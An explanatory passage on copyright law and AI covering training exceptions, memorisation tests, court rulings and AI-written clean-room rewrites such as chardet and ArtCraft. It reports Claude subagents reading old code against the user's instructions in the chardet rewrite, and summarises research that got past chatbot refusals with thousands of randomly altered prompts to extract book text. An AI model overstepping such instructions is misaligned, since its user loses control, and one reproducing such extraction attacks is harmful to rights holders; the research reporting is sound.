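Chinese regulators' technical guidance is more specific. A 2024 document on security requirements for AI services tells providers to keep the licence for any open-source data they use, and not to collect web pages whose owners have closed them to crawlers through robots.txt or other technical means. Although the guidance isn't a copyright statute, providers have a practical reason to follow it because they have to show regulators a security assessment before they launch a public service.

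### The 200,000 items in each place

The table shows how much the developer can copy by relying only on an exception, if every page and file contains some protected expression.

| Where the copying happens | Recipe pages | Open-source files | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, company | 90,000 | 90,000 | Both kinds of opt-out probably count now |
| EU, university research | 100,000 | 90,000 | The research exception doesn't cover programs |
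| Britain, company | None | None | The exception is for non-commercial research |
| Japan | Nearly all | Nearly all | An opt-out matters mainly if the site sells its data for analysis |
| Singapore | 100,000 | 100,000 | Contract terms can't exclude the exception |
| India | None clearly | None clearly | Under the proposed licence, all of them for a fee |
| China | None clearly | None clearly | Regulators' guidance also rules out the 7,000 of each behind robots.txt |

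The developer's position on code is better than the table suggests. An open-source licence already lets anyone copy the file, and the most widely used licences add few conditions for copies that stay inside a company. The GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft licence, adds none for such copies. A company in Britain could therefore probably copy all 100,000 files for training under their licences, but it has no permission to copy the recipe pages. An opt-out in robots.txt probably doesn't cancel a licence that the programmer has already given to everyone, though no court in these countries seems to have decided the point. The licences' other conditions apply when the company distributes something that contains the code.

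A developer can also choose where to copy. National copyright law generally covers only copying within the country, so a company could train in Singapore on everything and sell the finished model in Germany. Szpunar discussed whether EU law can protect an owner against training abroad, but the judges won't decide that question if they follow his advice that the training questions are hypothetical. The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, requiring companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs.

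## Checking a model and its outputs for copied expression

A developer that had the right to make all its training copies can still infringe copyright if its model reproduces protected wording. Checking an output is fairly simple, because anyone can compare it with the original. It is harder to check a model, because nobody can read a recipe or a program in its weights. Researchers instead give the model part of a work and see whether it can produce the rest.

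### Measuring memorisation

The standard test takes a 100-token passage, roughly 75 English words, from a work in the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A single attempt can miss a memorized passage, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random and might reproduce the passage only one time in ten.

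Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated how often a model would succeed. The chance of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the fifty correct tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If every correct token has a 90% chance, the model's chance of producing the whole passage is about 0.5%, or one in 200. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. Even to reach that threshold, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%.

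To check that a model couldn't meet the threshold through general skill at English alone, researchers tested models on novels published after their training. Copyright notices and popular quotations still met it because they appear all over the web. In one of the novels, the most likely remaining passage had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated.

They then tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books, moving the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. Many of the models had been trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Most models had memorised very little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, though only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3.

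The table shows how much of two books is in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. The second book is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
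| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books, so a work's presence in a training set is weak evidence that the model can recite it. Developers' choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%.

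The result also depends on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with a 50-token prefix, and nearly 80% with an 800-token one. A developer that tests only short prompts can therefore miss text the model is able to reproduce. In the most extreme case, the researchers started the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its own output back to it. It produced a nearly exact copy of the entire first *Harry Potter* book.

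### Getting text out of commercial chatbots

People mostly use commercial models, which companies train to refuse requests for copyrighted text and equip with filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more if the reply was close enough. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, almost unbroken stretches. This measure allows small errors but ignores scattered matching phrases.

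Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied, returning 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers then sent many versions of the instruction with random changes, such as swapped letters and odd capitals, until one worked. Claude returned 95.8% of the book after 258 versions. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter, having returned 4.0% of the book.

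These were the best runs on a famous book. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The companies have since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe current chatbots. They still matter for rulings like *Bartz*, which relied on filters to keep memorised text from the public. A court might now ask how well such filters work, although an ordinary reader would not send 258 garbled requests.

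### Why common code comes back more often

Programmers constantly copy, adapt and rewrite the same routines, whereas most sentences in a novel are unique. In 2021 Albert Ziegler, a researcher at GitHub, examined about 450,000 suggestions that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had made to GitHub employees. Automatic filtering left 185 that shared a long stretch with the training code. He judged that 144 of these were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code that people can hardly write any other way. He classed only the other 41 as recitation. Each of those appeared in at least ten training files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred.

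GitHub was studying its own product, Copilot, which was then new, but university researchers found similar influences. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Ali Al-Kaswan, Maliheh Izadi and Arie van Deursen picked out training samples that looked extractable and recovered 47% of them from a model with 16 billion weights. Larger models memorised more, and all the models memorised files full of data, such as long lists, more readily than ordinary code.

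Models often reproduce short functional passages, partly because the passages are repeated in the training data and partly because they are predictable. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often than one that appeared once. The first half of a leap-year test leaves few ways to finish it, so a model may complete it correctly without having memorised any particular file.

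The second reason makes the memorisation test less reliable for functional works. Cooper and colleagues checked their 0.1% threshold against new novels, but fifty tokens of standard Python could pass it in a program the model has never seen, because most of the tokens are easy to predict. Anyone who uses the test on code or recipes should therefore also run it on similar material written after the model's training and see how often that passes.

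This mostly helps developers, because the passages a model is most likely to repeat usually have the least copyright protection. Any coding model's weights probably contain the volunteer's leap-year line in some form, but probably not his remark about the drunken clerk, which appears in one file. The exception is distinctive writing that many people have copied. In 2021 a programmer showed that Copilot would reproduce a famous routine from the game *Quake III Arena*, including its author's profane comments, and then attach the wrong licence.

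### Are the weights a copy?

Courts in Munich and London answered this question within a week of each other in November 2025, and their answers look opposite.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns rather than texts, and that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts. The regional court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It reasoned that the outputs matched the lyrics too closely for chance, so the weights had to contain them. In the court's view, lyrics stored as probabilities still count as a copy, because a copy need not be readable by eye as long as a machine can make it perceptible. OpenAI has appealed, and the appeal was still open in August 2026, according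 to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", that Suno had undisputedly used in training. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that training infringes if relatively simple prompts make the model reproduce the works, and that the mining exception doesn't cover memorisation. The order printed in Bavaria's legal database (Gesetze Bayern) separately forbids copying the songs for training in the United States and storing them in Germany as parameters (weights).

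The judges also applied American law to the training and found that fair use didn't excuse it, PPC Land reports. Their finding doesn't bind American courts. Reed Smith notes that only a collecting society can bring such a claim about copying abroad in a German court, so a food blogger couldn't bring one as GEMA did. The judgment is not yet final, according to CMS.

In London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty, a photograph agency, had dropped its claim over training, so the main copyright question was whether Stability AI infringed by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available in Britain. British law forbids importing or dealing in an article that is an "infringing copy". Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's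 weights had never stored Getty's photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the judges had different evidence. GEMA showed that simple prompts made the model reproduce its lyrics. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training the model would have infringed if it had taken place in Britain. It didn't argue that the weights contained its photographs, so Smith didn't have to decide whether a model that demonstrably reproduces a work contains a copy of it. An English judge who saw Llama 3.1 70B reproduce the first *Harry Potter* book might still find a copy in its weights.

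The two courts probably disagree about what storage means. A file holds a text whether or not anyone opens it, while a model produces a text only with some probability and only after the right prompt. The Munich judges accepted reliable recall as storage, but a stricter judge could say that a system that has to generate a text each time is not storing it. The Munich view is more convincing for heavily memorised works, because a model with fixed weights produced the whole book from six tokens. The argument weakens as the probability of reproducing the text falls, and no court has said how low it can fall before the text no longer counts as stored.

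Whether a model counts as a copy matters a great deal to companies that publish weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that if Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of the books it has memorised, each download distributes another copy, and they conservatively assume a million downloads. American courts can award damages and also order the destruction of infringing copies. The researchers think the law may end up treating open models more harshly than closed ones for no good reason. One of them, Mark Lemley, had represented Meta, but the measurements don't depend on his opinion about policy.

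Functional works rarely raise the question in this form. If a model can reproduce only the quantities and bare steps from the leek tart page, it contains none of the blogger's protected expression, in Munich or elsewhere.

### Checking an output

Courts compare an output with an earlier work in much the same way as they compare two programs written by people. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Access.** The owner shows that the developer had the work and that the model took the passage from it. A training list, a crawler's log or a search of a public repository can supply the first part.
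2. **Filtration.** The court removes the unprotected elements of the original, as in *Altai*.
3. **Comparison.** The court asks whether the output repeats enough of what remains to matter.

Access is usually easier to prove against an AI company than against a rival author. According to Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), the Ninth Circuit recently tightened what a claimant must allege about access in the age of social media algorithms. But a company that admits to training on all public code has largely conceded access to that code. The person checking should still look at the prompt and any pages the chatbot fetched while answering. If either contained the original, the output is not evidence of what the model has memorised, though it may still infringe.

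Suppose the archive volunteer extends his date converter, because some registers give the year in Roman numerals. He publishes this function:

```python
def roman_to_int(text):
    values = {"I": 1, "V": 5, "X": 10, "L": 50, "C": 100, "D": 500, "M": 1000}
    total = 0
    for i, letter in enumerate(text):
        value = values[letter]
        if i + 1 < len(text) and value < values[text[i + 1]]:
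            total -= value
        else:
            total += value
    return total
```

A museum's programmer later asks a coding assistant for a Roman numeral converter and receives the same ten lines, identical to the last character.

The volunteer can show that the developer had access, because his repository was public. He will struggle to show that the assistant took the function from him. Thousands of people have written this function for programming courses and job interviews, many in nearly the same words, so an exact match is weak evidence that the code came from any one source.

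Filtration then removes almost everything. The purpose of the function is an idea. The seven values are facts, and so is the rule that a smaller numeral before a larger one counts as negative. The code tests the length of the text because Python would otherwise stop with an error at the last letter. Most programmers would choose names such as `total` and `value`. The volunteer chose to look ahead to the next letter instead of reading the numeral from right to left, but that is a choice between methods, and it left him only a few sensible ways to write the code.

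No protected expression remains to compare, so the assistant hasn't infringed, even though it copied every line. The volunteer's best reply is that near-identical copying infringes even thin protection, but that would help him only if he had chosen or arranged something creatively, and here the task dictated the choices. A European court would probably reach the same result because the function shows no free and creative choices.

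Suppose the volunteer had put a comment above the function: "Masons charged by the letter, so be suspicious of a cheap year." If the assistant repeats it, he has much better evidence of copying, because nobody else is likely to have written that sentence. Copyright also protects the comment, although an American court might think it too short to matter, as with the blogger's remark about salting.

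The volunteer would have made many more decisions about the structure of a 500-line module, and some of them would probably survive filtration.

### What *Doe v. GitHub* decided

The programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot never asked a court to make this comparison. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, pointed out that the programmers did not claim the generated code infringed their copyright. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It forbids people to remove or alter copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms, when they know or should know that this will help someone infringe.

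A section 1202 claim doesn't require a registered copyright, and plaintiffs can recover between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. An ordinary infringement claim would also have led straight to filtration, where the court sets aside unprotected elements, and short pieces of functional code often have little left after that.

In *Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), a case in the Northern District of California, programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produced their open-source code without the author's name and notice. Most open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to keep both. The programmers also alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy and even more often a near-identical one.

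On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, found that the programmers had standing to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But he held that their own allegations defeated the claim, because removing a notice means taking it off a copy of an existing work, and Copilot creates new works that never carried the notice. Someone who creates such a work, he wrote, "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, whose title names the wrong court).

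Lower courts had disagreed about whether section 1202 applies only when the second work is identical to the first. Miller instead asked whether someone had removed a notice. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, but a claimant needs facts showing that it happened. CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting GitHub, so its reading of the ruling's limits deserves some weight.

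Calling the output a new work is awkward, because the programmers had alleged essentially verbatim copying, which copyright law would normally treat as making a copy. The ruling makes more sense as a narrow point about section 1202. Copilot generates code token by token from its weights, so there is no notice to remove when it produces an output. A company might have removed notices earlier, while cleaning the training files. The programmers tried to argue this on appeal, but the court refused to consider it because they hadn't raised it properly, and said their complaint "is not about training."

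Other claimants can still make that argument. In December 2025 Judge Stein let a publisher's claim that OpenAI intentionally removed copyright information go forward in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, according to Barry Sookman (2025). Anthropic told the judge in the *Concord* lyrics case about the Ninth Circuit's ruling a day after it came out, and said the ruling supported dismissing the music publishers' section 1202 claim.

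The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, because the parties had not raised that question. It also left two claims for breach of contract with the trial court. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists breach of the open-source licences among the claims that survived in 2023. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision is easy to read too much into and that generating code may still infringe copyright.

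Under the ruling, the volunteer can't use section 1202 in the western states merely because an assistant repeated his remark about the clerk without his name. He can sue for infringement if he registers his copyright first and the remark is substantial enough. If he published the converter under a licence that requires attribution, he can also try the contract claim.

### Summaries and the facts inside them

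An output can take a lot from a work without repeating any sentence exactly. Three New York rulings from 2025 show how judges have distinguished summaries that may infringe copyright from those that don't. All three came at the start of a lawsuit, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, and none decided whether the summaries were fair use.

In April Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT's summaries of its articles infringed copyright. He found that the summaries, which were bulleted lists, differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. The summaries and the articles had mostly facts in common.

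In October, in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, Judge Stein let novelists' claims proceed. ChatGPT had produced a summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* that was a small fraction of the book's length and used different words. Stein thought a jury could still find it substantially similar because it conveyed the plot, characters and setting, all of which Martin had invented. He reached different results in the two cases partly because copyright protects the events a novelist invents but not the facts a reporter records.

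On 13 November Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss similar claims in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, which news publishers had brought against a Canadian AI company. Cohere relied on Stein's April ruling and argued that its summaries repeated only facts. McMahon accepted that copyright does not protect facts. But she found that the publishers had given examples of summaries that went well beyond briefly stating facts and followed their articles' wording, tone and order. A paraphrase of a news story can therefore infringe if it keeps the way the reporter told it.

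Functional works are closer to news than to novels, and in one respect they are even safer to summarise. The equivalent of a plot in a repair manual is the order of the steps, which is a method, and copyright doesn't protect methods. A chatbot can therefore summarise a manual in any amount of detail without infringing if it writes its own explanations. If it keeps the manual's jokes, comparisons and warnings in their original sequence, McMahon's reasoning applies, even if it rephrases each of them. A numbered list of bare steps is safer than a shortened version of the author's prose.

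McMahon's ruling makes it riskier to retell the aunt's story from the leek tart page in new words. A summary that recounts the Fridays at the sink in the blogger's order and with her details begins to resemble Cohere's summaries.

### The company or the person who typed the prompt

American courts hold someone directly liable for an infringing output only if that person performed some voluntary act, which lawyers call volitional conduct. Anthropic argues in *Concord*, which is still undecided, that its users perform that act by asking for lyrics.

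The argument comes from cases about internet providers and video recorders, where a customer chose what to copy. It fits chatbots poorly because a user may not make that choice. The museum's programmer, for example, only wanted to convert Roman numerals and had never heard of the volunteer. Copyhype (2026) criticises the rule for considering only who pressed the button and ignoring everyone who designed and ran the machine. It also argues that the question matters more since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* (2026) narrowed liability for other people's infringement. Copyright owners who can't sue a company for what its users do will try harder to show that the company itself infringed.

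Cooper and colleagues suggest a sensible way to divide responsibility. If a simple request produces a protected text, the developer should be responsible. If a user, who may be a claimant's own lawyer, sends hundreds or thousands of prompts to extract it, the user should share the responsibility. In both GEMA cases the prompts were simple, and the Munich court held the provider responsible.

A coding assistant is nearly always on the developer's side of that division, because people ask it for a function rather than somebody's copy of one, and they put the result into products they sell. The museum's programmer could infringe by publishing a protected passage even if she didn't know where it came from, because direct infringement doesn't require knowledge under American copyright law. A filter that blocks long matches with public code gives her some protection, but it will also block the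 ten lines that anyone may use.

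## Rebuilding existing software with AI

In 1982 Compaq wanted to sell computers that would run software written for the IBM PC, so it needed its own version of IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine. One team of engineers studied IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team, which had not seen the code, built a new BIOS from the specification. This process, called clean-room development, used to take several teams weeks or months. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, can do a version of it in hours, according to *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026).

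Clean-room records are evidence of independent work. A programmer who independently writes the same routine as somebody else hasn't infringed, however alike the two versions are, and Compaq's records of who had seen what could show that its second team never had access to IBM's code. But no law requires a clean room, and a company that doesn't use one can still win by showing that its new program contains nothing protected from the old one. Altai's new programmers never saw the old code, yet even Altai won its appeal on the comparison of the two programs.

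A clean-room specification can also pass on protected expression. Suppose a museum wants to replace the archive volunteer's date converter, and in the specification its first team tells the second to "grade each date sober, merry or under the table". The second team will then copy the volunteer's scale without having seen his code, and the scale is one of the few things in the program that copyright may protect. If the first team specifies only three grades of reliability, the second will choose its own words. The first team also needs a legal basis for its own work, because studying object code usually means copying it. In the United States that basis is normally fair use, as in *Sega*.

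### A five-day rewrite

The best-documented AI rebuild is of chardet, a free Python library that guesses a file's character encoding, the system that determines which numbers in the file stand for which letters. People download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim wrote the first version in 2006 by translating code from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, into Python. Chardet inherited the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. According to the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker in *The Chardet Controversy*, this kept it out of Python's standard library, which requires permissive licences.

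Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, had wanted to change the licence for years. In February 2026 he typed a list of requirements on his phone and had Anthropic's Claude write a new version from scratch. The work took five days, and he thinks it would have taken him months alone. He released version 7.0 in early March under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code if they keep its notice. The new version was more than 40 times as fast as the old one.

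Blanchard describes his method as an approximation of a clean room. He knew the old code well and wrote the requirements. Claude started in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old code or use anything under a copyleft licence. Blanchard later published the session logs, which show how often the subagents Claude started for particular tasks turned to the old files.

| Date | What the agents did | Had he asked? | What they took |
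|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Tried twice to list the old project's files | No, and he refused | Nothing |
| 25 February | Read `charsets.py` | Yes | The era each encoding belongs to |
| 25 February | Read `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Yes | Character substitutes, and which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | Read `__init__.py` from two old versions | Indirectly, by asking for a speed comparison | Names and types of parameters |
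| 27 February | Read `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` in full | No | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names and some default settings |

Blanchard lists three sessions in his summary in which agents read old code despite his instructions, but his log shows that he had asked for most of what they read. The most serious read, on 27 February, put all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` into the model's context, the text it can consult while writing. A model can copy from its context far more exactly than from its training data.

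Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier, so the file can't have influenced that part, but it could have influenced the code that lets older programs work with the new version. Blanchard adds that version-control records attribute 510 of the lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. Each line is attributed to whoever last changed it, so the records are weak evidence of who first wrote it.

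Chardet was also in Claude's training data, and no instruction could change that. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe the library from memory, it explained the internal design in detail, including how the code classifies particular bytes. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors and invented names for states that the real code leaves as bare numbers. Blanchard concluded that it couldn't reliably reproduce the source. His conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, since a model may describe a file badly and still continue it accurately from its first few lines. The prefix test that Cooper and colleagues ran on books would check this more directly.

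The same problem affects tools that automate the work of the two teams. In PHALUS (Private Headless Automated License Uncoupling System), one agent reads public documentation and writes a specification, and a second agent reads only the specification and writes the code. This separation controls what the agents read during the job, but if the model behind the second agent was trained on the original package, that agent has already been exposed to the original code, unlike Compaq's second team.

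### What the similarity scores measure

To show that none of the old code had survived, Blanchard ran JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch plagiarism in programming assignments. It reduces each program to a sequence of tokens, ignoring variable names and layout, and looks for matching runs. Version 7.0's similarity to version 6.0 was 0.04% on average and 1.30% at most. Fifteen of the seventeen earlier pairs of consecutive releases he tested averaged above 80%.

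JPlag calculates the two scores differently. If *m* is the number of matching tokens, and *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two programs:

average = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

maximum = *m* / the smaller of *a* and *b*

The average can hide wholesale copying when one program is much longer than the other. Versions 5.2 and 6.0 had an average similarity of 3.30% but a maximum similarity of 80.05%. Blanchard had carried the old detection code over unchanged and added so much other material that, judging from the two scores, 6.0 was nearly fifty times as long as 5.2. He accepts that 6.0 was still a derivative work under the LGPL.

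The 0.04% for version 7.0 is therefore low largely because 6.0 is so big, and 1.30% is the better figure. It comes from three matches totalling 47 tokens: some import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happens to have the same pattern as a series of true-or-false settings.

The highest similarity score can overstate copying. When Blanchard ran a second tool, Copydetect, file by file, the highest score was 59%, between a new file and an old one. The new file has three lines, and nearly every Python package that runs from the command line has a similar file.

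Code can be a derivative work even if its similarity score is very low. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that if somebody used a model to translate chardet into Lisp, a similarity checker would find little in common, yet most people would say the new code derived from the old. Chardet's own history supports his point. Mozilla's original was in C++ and Pilgrim's version was in Python, so a comparison of tokens would have found almost nothing in common, but everyone still treated Pilgrim's version as bound by Mozilla's licence.

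A court would therefore also compare structure, as in *Altai*, and Blanchard does this too. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own tables and running score. Version 7.0 sends the text through twelve stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the candidates. Blanchard also looked at encoding detectors written by Google, IBM and a Firefox developer. They share broad techniques, which suggests that the task requires them. Blanchard has an interest in the result, but he has published enough for a critic to check it.

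### The tables that match exactly

Older encodings often lack characters such as the curly quotation mark, so chardet keeps a table of substitutes, such as a straight mark for a curly one. The old and new versions hold the table in different code, but the pairs are the same. Blanchard says each pair is a fact with one correct answer. Lawyers would add that the merger doctrine applies, since there is hardly any other way to record that a straight mark replaces a curly one.

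This argument is stronger for some tables than for others. A straight quotation mark is the only sensible substitute for a curly one, but an em dash could become one hyphen or two. Sorting encodings into eras, such as "modern web" and "legacy regional", leaves even more room for choice, so a court might give that grouping thin protection. Blanchard's better argument there is that he made the classification himself for version 6.0, and an author can relicense his own work on any terms he likes.

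### Pilgrim's objection

Pilgrim, who had left public life online in 2011, argued on chardet's GitHub page soon after the release that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He wrote that the LGPL covers modified versions and that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original code. He called the claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant and said that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

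American courts can find infringement even when the copying was subconscious, as one did in 1976 over George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord", so ten years of reading the old code is a real risk. But that exposure proves only access. A claimant still has to identify something protected in the new program, and the main question there is whether the rewrite is complete.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, made this point in a comment that Willison reproduces. He saw no basis for requiring version 7.0 to carry the LGPL, because nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable material in it that carried over from earlier versions. He also said he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright and calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen.

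Meeker also argues that using AI can help by placing a neutral actor between the new code and the person who knows the old code. That would be true of a model that had never been exposed to chardet, but Claude had. Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the LGPL, told The Register that there was nothing clean about a model that had ingested the code it was asked to reimplement. She is right if "clean" describes the process, as Blanchard concedes, but his defence depends on the resulting code.

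Much of the anger was about the name. Corbet thinks a new library with a name like "detectchar" would have drawn far fewer objections, and Meeker suggests that keeping the old name may have been a strategic mistake. Blanchard kept it so that existing users would get the faster version automatically.

If Fontana and Meeker are right, anyone with a coding agent can replace a copyleft library with a permissive one, provided the new code is different enough. Blanchard accepts that this weakens copyleft. Meeker expects fewer such rewrites than critics fear, because a rewrite made only to escape a licence leaves its owner with a separate version to maintain, which nearly always costs more than complying. Coding agents may reduce that cost, since they can maintain the replacement as well as write it.

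### How ArtCraft built its Adobe replacements

In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released free, open-source versions of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat, under the name ArtCraft. He used Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about two weeks earlier, to write them in the Rust programming language. Versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint followed within days, according to TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI has now created Word, Excel*.

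Headlines overstated how finished the programs are. Thomas first predicted full parity with Adobe within a month, then wrote on the forum Hacker News that the software was nowhere near ready. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close”* (2026) reports that his roadmap listed the software as 45% ready for real work, with an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agents' time still needed. Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) tested the programs and found them fast and familiar, but with rough menus and colour pickers.

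Accounts differ on how Thomas built them. According to Guadamuz, ArtCraft's website and GitHub pages describe clean-room work from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's programs behave. Ars Technica called it "AI-powered reverse engineering", as quoted in Rao (2026), *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation*. These descriptions are compatible, because reverse engineering includes studying a program from the outside. In *The end to proprietary software*, a post on the forum Free Republic, srmanuel (2026) claims that ArtCraft fed Adobe's object code to Claude, but offers no evidence.

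The first account is therefore better supported, although it comes from the developers. Guadamuz doubts that anyone yet knows whether it would stand up to scrutiny. A critic could use Blanchard's logs to find the file that his agents shouldn't have read, but ArtCraft's description doesn't allow that kind of check.

The label "clean-room" doesn't settle much by itself. In September the developer of the image editor Paint.NET described Claude's new version of Microsoft's Direct2D graphics library as both "clean-room" and "reverse-engineered" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said he couldn't possibly review all 180,000 lines.

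### Specifications or binaries

If ArtCraft worked only from specifications and observation, it made no intermediate copy of Adobe's code, and in Europe the observation right would protect that kind of study. Adobe would then have to find protected expression in the new programs, either in code the model had memorised or in something visible on screen.

ArtCraft's legal position is weaker on its screens. Thomas set out to recreate Adobe's interface as well as its tools, and a clean room is no defence to copying the interface, because whoever writes the specification is looking at the screens being copied. *Lotus v. Borland* held that copyright did not protect menu commands, but the ruling did not extend to screen displays, and an English court found that some of easyJet's screens infringed copyright. Using its own names and icons reduces ArtCraft's risk, but a distinctive panel layout or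 a copied set of tool icons could still infringe.

One added problem with working from binaries, the object code files that Adobe ships, is that decompiling them requires copying them. American courts excused such copying in *Sega* and *Connectix*, even for a competing product. But Accolade, the defendant in *Sega*, had no alternative, whereas anyone can learn a good deal about Photoshop by using it and reading the published format. The European right to decompile for interoperability is unlikely to cover decompiling seven applications to replace them.

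The second problem is whether the new code copies Adobe's. Decompiled code lacks the original comments and variable names, and Guadamuz thinks the result is unlikely to share any code with the original. But copyright can protect more than the exact lines. An agent that turned each decompiled function into Rust would be translating Adobe's program, as in Corbet's Lisp example, and the translation could keep much of the program's structure even if no line matched.

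Adobe and Microsoft do not appear to have sued over ArtCraft, and Pilgrim does not appear to have sued over chardet. An American copyright owner has three years to bring a claim, so a few months without a lawsuit is little evidence that none will come. No court has ruled on a rebuild written by AI.

### Rebuilding video games from the binaries

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games openly work from binaries. They write source code, compile it and compare the result with the original game, revising the code until the two match. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that AI was doing work that used to take volunteer teams years. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced its closure on 15 October, saying AI had broken the community side of the work. Games suit AI agents well because the comparison is automatic, so an agent can try thousands of versions of a function without anyone checking them.

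This is close to the opposite of a clean room. The hobbyists' source code may look nothing like the studio's, with new names and no original comments, but it compiles into the studio's object code, which copyright protects as part of the program. A closer match is stronger evidence of copying. *Sega* doesn't help the hobbyists much either, because Accolade copied code as a step towards making its own games, while the hobbyists' product is the copy itself.

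The hobbyists mainly argue that they want to preserve old games, fix bugs and make games run on new machines, and that many projects leave out the artwork and music, so players need their own copy of the game. These points about purpose and market could matter under fair use, especially for a game nobody sells any more. They would matter less if the publisher still sold the game or planned a new edition. Take-Two Interactive sued programmers over rebuilt source code for two *Grand Theft Auto* games in 2021, but the dispute produced no ruling on fair use.

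### Who owns code written by AI

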